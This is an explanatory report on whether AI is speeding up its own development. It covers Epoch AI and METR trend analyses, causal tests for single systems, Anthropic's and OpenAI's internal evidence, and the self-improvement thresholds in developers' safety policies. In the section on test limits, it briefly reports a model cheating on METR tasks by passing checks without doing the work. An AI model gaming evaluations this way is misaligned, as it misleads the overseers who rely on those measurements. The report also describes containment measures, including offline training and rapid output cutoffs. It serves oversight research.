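where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and a model one unit better has a 73 percent chance. Like the link scales described earlier, this one has no maximum.

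The group then fitted eight curves to each measure. One is a single straight line. Another uses two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third can break at whatever date best fits the data. The other five can bend upward, ranging from a curve that steepens very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

Flexible curves have an unfair advantage when curves are compared by their fit to past data. A parabola, for example, always fits at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a parabola with no bend. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the results of the following six months. It then added the next result, fitted the curves again and repeated the test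 until the data ran out.

The pair of lines fit best overall on the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started above the older trend and have improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

Epoch AI tested whether this result came from the way it selected the models. When companies release models more often, for example, progress can look faster than it is. The broad conclusions held when Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two kinds of daily series, one of which corrects for the pace of releases.

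The best fit is two straight lines, meaning the slope changes once and then stays constant, as one would expect if companies had found a better training method. If AI were speeding up its own improvement, the slope would be more likely to keep rising. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't rule out a slope that is still rising.

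It's also unclear what caused the break. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, companies let them use more computing power when answering, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) became a bigger part of development. None of these changes requires AI to do research. The timing also suggests that AI's own work played only a small part, because reasoning models arrived in 2024 and Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code in early 2025.

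The acceleration may also be narrower than it seems. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have targeted them. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML might mean that progress elsewhere has been steadier. This is weak evidence, though, because the index covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived and could easily miss a change.

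### How fast time horizons are growing

To measure a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

METR's table of January 2026 gives different doubling times for different starting dates. The last column converts them into yearly growth.

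| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If horizons had grown at a constant rate since 2019, the rows would be roughly equal. The differences point to an acceleration, but they are a poor estimate of its size because the last row uses the fewest models and all three rows share the most recent ones. Someone who picks the starting date after seeing the data can also influence the estimated growth rate.

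Growth looks less dramatic when measured from a few individual models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do roughly 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. By these figures, the time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. METR's January table puts Sonnet 3.7 at only 60 minutes, which would make the growth 15-fold and then 12-fold. Neither set of figures shows growth speeding up in the second year.

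Part of the rapid growth may also come from METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be almost equally hard for AI. The Claude models' time horizons rose through most of this range between March 2024 and early 2025, when horizons seemed to start growing faster.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of compute spending. A company can increase a small part of its budget very quickly, but once that part is large, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. If this explanation is right, the acceleration came largely from increased spending on reinforcement learning and will fade even if AI's contribution to research doesn't change.

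### When the tests run out

Time horizons have become less useful for checking such forecasts because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. If a model fails very few tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent is longer than any task METR has, so METR has to extrapolate. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what it can measure with its tasks.

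METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are so uncertain that they could mean progress has stalled or become faster than ever. The model's estimated time horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated (passed a task's checks without doing the work as intended). Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the first figure is a slight decline, the second is about two and a half doublings, and the third is at least four and a half.

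A newer estimate covers GPT-6 Astra on a different measure. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model does when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning first. It puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. In an earlier forecast using data up to April 2026, the same testers expected this kind of horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

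Astra seems to be years ahead of that forecast, but the estimate is wide because Astra solved nearly all of these tasks. One model beating a forecast also isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or has just jumped once.

METR avoided some of these problems in its October assessment of Anthropic by using benchmark scores more broadly. It found that the scores of the company's models had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is the best recent sign that progress is still speeding up, though it covers only one company.

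### Finding the cause in a single system

A trend can't show what caused it. For a single AI system, Chojecki's scale includes two tests that can. The first uses a frozen control, which is a copy of the system that nobody changes. Testers score both the system and the copy before and after a change, and subtract one gain from the other:

net gain = (system after − system before) − (control after − control before)

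In Chojecki's example, an agent gives itself a new indexer, a tool for finding stored information. The agent's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, and the control's from 0.78 to 0.80. The net gain is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, so a third of the apparent improvement did not come from the indexer.

An unchanged copy can score higher on a second test by luck or because something outside it has improved, such as a search service that both versions use. The formal definition doesn't account for outside changes, because it assumes that the control's expected score stays the same. To remove outside effects, testers have to run the control again under the new conditions instead of reusing its first result.

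The subtraction also adds noise, since the net gain depends on four measured scores. If each has an independent standard error of 0.01, the net gain has a standard error of 0.02. The 95 percent interval in the example would then run from about 0 to 0.08. Running all the versions on the same tasks, as Chojecki requires, can narrow the interval.

The second test, called ablation, removes the change to see whether the gain disappears. Without the indexer, the example system should fall to 0.80, the same score as the control. Chojecki requires the score to return to roughly its level before the change, which was 0.78, and the net gain to be about zero. These two conditions could conflict here. At 0.80 the net gain is zero, but a tester who allowed a difference of only 0.01 from the original score would reject the indexer, even though it had caused the entire net gain.

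Ablation can also assign too much credit. If an agent makes two changes that work only in combination and together raise its score by 0.06, removing either one eliminates the whole gain. Each change is then credited with 0.06, for a total of 0.12.

Neither test shows whether the AI or a person was responsible for the change. To account for this, Chojecki multiplies the net gain by an autonomy factor, the average of the agent's shares of proposing, carrying out and checking the change. If the agent proposed the indexer and wrote all its code, but people did 30 percent of the checking, the factor would be (1 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.9, and the net gain of 0.04 would count as 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036.

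The self-revision score adds up these results over a period but treats every negative net gain as zero, so useless changes can raise it. If a change does nothing and its measured net gain has a standard error of 0.02, it still adds about 0.008 on average, because only positive errors count. Ten such changes with an autonomy factor of 0.9 would add about 0.07, twice as much as the indexer. Counting negative results would remove this bias.

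### Why a laboratory has no control

A controlled test of AI's effect on a whole company would need a second company with the same staff, chips and ideas but no help from AI. No such company exists, and real companies change in many ways at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

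These increases would produce rapid progress by themselves. If salaries make up a third of research costs and chips the rest, and staff grows 2.5-fold while chips grow 3.3-fold, total research effort grows by

2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0

times a year. A company could triple its research effort every year without getting any help from AI. If it then started buying chips even faster, its progress would speed up, and a chart of benchmark scores would look much the same as if AI had done the extra work.

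It is hard to isolate AI's contribution by subtracting the effects of people and chips from overall progress. Researchers already estimate progress in algorithms as a remainder, the part of capability growth that more training compute doesn't explain, and that remainder includes human ideas and better data as well as AI's contribution. Estimates of its size also differ widely, as the earlier discussion of feedback loops showed, so AI's share could easily be smaller than the differences between them.

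Even perfect records wouldn't always show how much of a speedup was due to AI. For example, extra chips alone might speed up research by 20 percent and AI agents alone by 10 percent, while the two together might double its speed because the agents can use the chips to run more experiments. Most of the gain would come from the combination. An analyst could reasonably credit it to the chips, the agents or both, so any figure for AI-attributable acceleration needs a rule for assigning shared gains.

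Temporarily removing AI from a laboratory may not solve this problem. When a company loses one input, it moves the others around, so the periods before and after differ in more than one way. OpenAI came close to such an experiment in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model had dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. This illustrates the shift in inputs, but it didn't test how useful AI is to researchers, because the restriction was on developing a model.

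### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that AI "leads" at this level.

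According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work the company measured was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. An Anthropic model therefore rated the work of Anthropic models, and any shared blind spot could affect both steps.

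The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent also exaggerates the change, because the index counts only tasks that reach AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them up to it. To illustrate roughly, suppose that levels of automation across tasks follow a bell curve. Going from 1 to 26 percent is then a shift of 1.7 standard deviations, and a second equal shift would raise the share to about 85 percent. The index would rise by 25 points and then by 59, so it would seem to accelerate even if automation were advancing steadily.

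Most importantly, the index doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a task that takes as long as before, or one that contributes little to the next model.

Anthropic's training-code exercise, in which the speedup rose from 3-fold to 52-fold, is better evidence of a change in the models' abilities because each model gets the same task. But Anthropic warns against using these figures to measure how much faster it trains its real models, and recommends using them only to compare models with each other and with people.

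In an experiment that went further, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents choose their own approach to an open problem in AI safety, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which matter most for the company's progress.

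The company's broadest evidence is the staff survey behind the fourfold productivity figure discussed earlier. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR raised a similar concern about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

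Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, according to its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The public conclusion of its August risk report was the same.

Output can rise fourfold while progress rises less than twofold. If labor accounts for a third of total research effort, making people four times as productive raises that effort only about 1.6 times, as calculated earlier. If labor accounts for half, the effort doubles. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on labor's share as well as on the survey.

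The system cards also report tests of research skill, with uneven results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Models with this profile would probably speed up some kinds of research a lot and others hardly at all.

### OpenAI's evidence

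OpenAI's data from September 2026 mostly describe how much its researchers use AI. In mid-August, the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time humans worked. OpenAI reports that its median researcher by usage used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, and that the top tenth used more than $7,000.

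The figure of 3.1 counts the agents' running time, regardless of what they achieved. Several agents may try the same problem, and some of their work may be useless, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's research staff in effect quadrupled. High spending shows that researchers find agents worth using, but the price list is a poor guide to how much research they get for the money.

The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. It rose along with the use of Codex and reached a record in August 2026. But the available computing power also grew significantly. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even if AI doesn't help them, so OpenAI describes the link with Codex as a correlation.

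Some of the most convincing but least precise evidence is that researchers at OpenAI seem to be asking other people for technical help less often. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. This suggests that agents are solving problems that used to interrupt research, although it doesn't show how much time they save overall.

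OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at their tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the published results leave out tasks with an unclear outcome, which could distort them. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40 and leave 20 unclear, the reported rate is 50 percent, while the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent. A change in how often outcomes are unclear could therefore look like a change in ability.

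The company doesn't use any of this to estimate how much AI has sped up progress. It believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the figures for code and experiments.

### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can provide the control that a laboratory lacks, at least for individual tasks. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because the assignment was random, the tasks done with AI and those done without it should have been about equally hard on average.

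The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward they estimated that it had made them about 20 percent faster. This mismatch is the main reason to distrust productivity surveys, including Anthropic's. The slowdown also supports Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, which is the starting point for their estimate of how much each gain in capability helps research.

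The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the trial predates today's agents. METR started a follow-up later in 2025. Its early estimates pointed toward a speed-up, but their confidence intervals still included no effect. METR also ran into a new problem because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so leaving them out made AI look less useful than it was. A fair comparison without AI becomes harder to find as people depend on it more.

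In a May 2026 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The workers METR surveyed may have used AI less or had weaker models, and the two surveys may have asked different questions, so we can't tell from the gap which group was more accurate.

Randomly assigning research teams an older or a newer model, as suggested earlier, would avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but the two groups could still affect each other's results. Teams share code and ideas, so the group with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the newer one, and the trial would underestimate the gain from the newer model. Teams may also compete for the same chips. If the group with the newer model used them more, it might slow the other group down and make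 the gain look too large.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Even a perfect trial of programming speed wouldn't show how much faster AI improves. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but some of that code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't gain four years of progress.

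Extra code can also run into limits other than human review. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. The company needs judgment to choose among them and chips to test them. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still only a minimal share of what coding agents write, which suggests that people still do most of the planning. By Amdahl's law, this human work limits how much faster a whole project can go.

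Research gains take time to reach a finished model. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August, and much of that work had probably not reached any model on the market by early October.

Because of this delay, AI-led work can explain little of the recent acceleration. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers the period since October 2025, but Claude was still leading less than 1 percent of the company's research in February 2026. The more likely causes are people using AI as an assistant, which METR's assessment emphasizes, along with more chips, more staff and better training methods. If the work that Claude now leads is useful, its effect should appear in models released over the coming months.

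## What thresholds have AI developers adopted?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies. Some thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as an entry-level researcher's job, and others on how fast AI advances, such as progress becoming twice as fast as it used to be. In November 2026, OpenAI also proposed industry-wide thresholds based on how well a model predicts text.

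### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with how the same researchers worked in 2024.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, that the model brings about in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

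OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Three months at that pace would produce about three new generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would therefore develop several more generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but the definition includes no test for recognizing a superhuman research scientist.

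When a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI faces a fairly mild requirement to have security controls that meet its High standard. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, the company must also guard against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) before using it on a large scale internally, but this doesn't apply to self-improvement. OpenAI treats High mainly as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

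At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people can identify and address them, and that people could lose control of the system. For this reason, it made self-improvement a separate category in version 2. Version 1 had treated it as one part of "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources.

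The gap between the two thresholds is wide enough that a model could triple the pace of progress, and be far beyond High, without meeting the lagging indicator for Critical. The self-improvement thresholds would still require only High-standard security for that model, unless it counted as a superhuman research scientist.

### Where OpenAI's models stand

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. Under version 2, this classification requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, as a Critical classification in self-improvement would.

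Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused only some work in August, when it suspected but had not confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Many research jobs involving Astra or hacking skills stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI then prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards. If it handled self-improvement the same way, a Critical classification would restrict some work temporarily rather than end development.

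Astra's cybersecurity classification doesn't determine its classification for self-improvement. OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening, which implies that no model had met the general description of Critical. Business Today also quotes the company as saying of such self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

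High is harder to judge from outside OpenAI. The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September sounds similar to the assistant in the definition of High, but OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can complete, while High depends on how much the model helps every researcher. Heavy use of AI by OpenAI's staff doesn't show that a model has reached High either, since an expensive agent can still be less useful than a mid-career engineer.

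The definitions may change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, but it was still using the framework to classify Astra in September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI published safeguards for three stages on November 18: research, internal use and external release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These stages cover a model's path from training to release and do not measure self-improvement.

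### Anthropic's move from jobs to progress

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it many times. According to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the first major change to the research thresholds came on March 31, 2025, when version 2.1 divided them into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in training compute plus gains from better algorithms.

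Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed AI R&D-4. This is a practical way to handle inconclusive evidence, because a report is much less of a burden than a pause and a company can reasonably write one before anyone has proved that a model crossed the threshold.

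Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. The new version also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

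The research threshold in version 3.0 was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities overall were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Version 3.1, from April 2, specified that it meant the pace of capabilities.

The clarification could determine whether Anthropic is above the threshold. In March, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That would far exceed a threshold of doubled productivity, but overall progress could still be less than twice as fast because research also depends on chips.

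Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, not doubling capability. If efficiency tripled every year during the baseline period, AI would have to increase it ninefold in one year.

Defining the threshold by the rate of progress instead of by a job changes which models cross it. A model could double the pace of progress just by assisting researchers, while a company that automated all its entry-level research might not do so if it had too few chips to test the results.

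Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require a pause. Version 3.2, from April 29, dealt with outside review. Version 3.3, from May 26, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between regular updates. Neither announcement mentions a change to the research threshold.

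Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2, although in its confidential report it considered a crossing plausible. METR's October finding that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast doesn't test this threshold directly. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, not with the policy's baseline of 2018 to 2024, so the increase over that baseline could be larger. But METR's figure also includes the effects of extra staff and chips, so the part that AI caused could be smaller.

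Anthropic has since added a waiting period that doesn't depend on measuring acceleration. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes the plan, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30. After training each new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model to help make its successors more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

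A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop, because a new model can't speed up work on its successor until the wait is over. If a development cycle takes six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by at most 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 33 to 49 percent. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, which is hard to judge when the same experiment can serve safety and other purposes.

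### Google DeepMind's levels and the EU's tiers

Google DeepMind has both kinds of threshold. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines "ML R&D acceleration level 1" as the point where using a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rates of 2020–2024. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

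The table compares the main thresholds.

| Threshold | Level or rate | Multiple | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Level | None | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Level | None | Human research scientists | Halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Rate | 5 | Progress in 2024 | Same as above |
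| Anthropic: AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | Level | None | Entry-level researchers | Explain how the company has reduced misalignment risks |
| Anthropic: current threshold | Rate | 2 | Progress in 2018–2024 | Assess the risk in Risk Reports; pausing is optional |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Rate | 2, as an example | Progress in 2020–2024 | Review the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
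| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | Level | None | Any AI research team at Google, at similar cost | Same as above |

(A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

The multiples are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the average for 2018–2024, OpenAI's factor of 5 would be a factor of 7.5 on Anthropic's baseline. The companies also measure different things. OpenAI measures how long it takes to produce a new generation of models, which can be a large or a small improvement. Anthropic refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, so the result depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts.

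None of these definitions sets a minimum slope or curvature for separate task families. The rate thresholds compare a recent slope with an older one, which roughly measures the curvature of AI progress as a whole. A sharp acceleration in programming could therefore be averaged out if other skills were improving slowly.

The definitions also don't state a confidence level, so Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether an estimate like METR's, whose interval spans 2, would count as crossing the threshold. The company would have to decide how much doubt to accept after seeing the result and knowing which answer would be more convenient.

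The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets some requirements for such thresholds. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on what a model can do. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They may use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit.

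The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider, but lets them decide where to set the tiers. A company could choose a factor of 2 or 5. The requirement that tiers be measurable is more demanding, and a "superhuman research-scientist agent" would probably need a more precise definition to meet it.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

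In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that companies could use to compare their models and set common limits. The essay includes OpenAI's own scores, though AI companies rarely publish theirs.

The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. Testers then look up the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the results over N tokens:

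log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.16, which means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or just loss.

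OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The next table lists the scores alongside the abilities OpenAI associates with them, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle columns follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

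| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

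These small differences compound over a longer passage. When the figure falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the model assigns a typical 100-token passage about 10 billion times as much probability.

### Why Pachocki favors perplexity

Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Techniques such as reinforcement learning then put that intelligence to use. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because good predictions allow the same data to be stored in less space. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a drop in log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.76 cuts the average from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token.

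In his view, surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, so a limit on perplexity would apply before anyone knew exactly what those abilities were. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, so a threshold based on known tasks could miss them.

Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a score of about 0.76, solutions to old problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027", with a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining.

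Perplexity also avoids the need to work out how much of a speed-up AI caused. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's argument that perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A perplexity limit would apply equally whether people or AI had found the improvements.

This makes perplexity easier to use than a twofold rate of progress, but it also means perplexity doesn't measure self-improvement. A company could reach the limit without any help from AI, or it could use AI to improve everything except pretraining and never reach it. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation.

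A limit on training compute would be simpler to check, but it would miss gains from better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) is a blog post that collects reactions to the proposal. In it, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity prefers perplexity because a compute limit would miss those gains. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

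### The limits of the measure

Mint quotes Pachocki conceding four weaknesses, one of which is that companies use different training data and tests. OpenAI's scores come from its own code, which another company presumably can't use as a test. Pachocki believes companies could find comparable methods if they agreed to be transparent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objects that scores from different companies are not directly comparable.

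Log-perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If the values of −ln p for a 1,000-character passage add up to 240, the log-perplexity is 0.80 when the model divides the passage into 300 tokens and 0.96 when it uses 250 longer ones. A shared standard could avoid this difficulty by measuring loss per character, which is 0.24 in both cases, but it would still need a shared set of texts.

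The same problem might affect OpenAI's own trend, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. According to the blogger thezvi, critics worry that the published scores don't correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI itself describes its test set as small.

The second weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki admits nobody could have easily predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, goes further and says nobody did predict it. If so, companies can't calculate which limit would be safe. They could only choose one with a margin below the best existing models and look for new abilities after each small step.

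Third, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of the data is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above 0. Pachocki expects that progress will look slower near this minimum, but that each small gain will bring a larger improvement in intelligence.

Perplexity is hard to use for slope or curvature because its floor is unknown. Suppose three successive models score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.72, so the raw gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.60, the first step removes 33 percent of the avoidable loss (the score minus the floor) and the second removes 40 percent, so progress is speeding up. If the floor is 0.20, the shares are 14 and 13 percent, so progress is slowing slightly. A limit at a fixed score doesn't depend on the floor, which is a good reason to use perplexity as a level rather than a rate.

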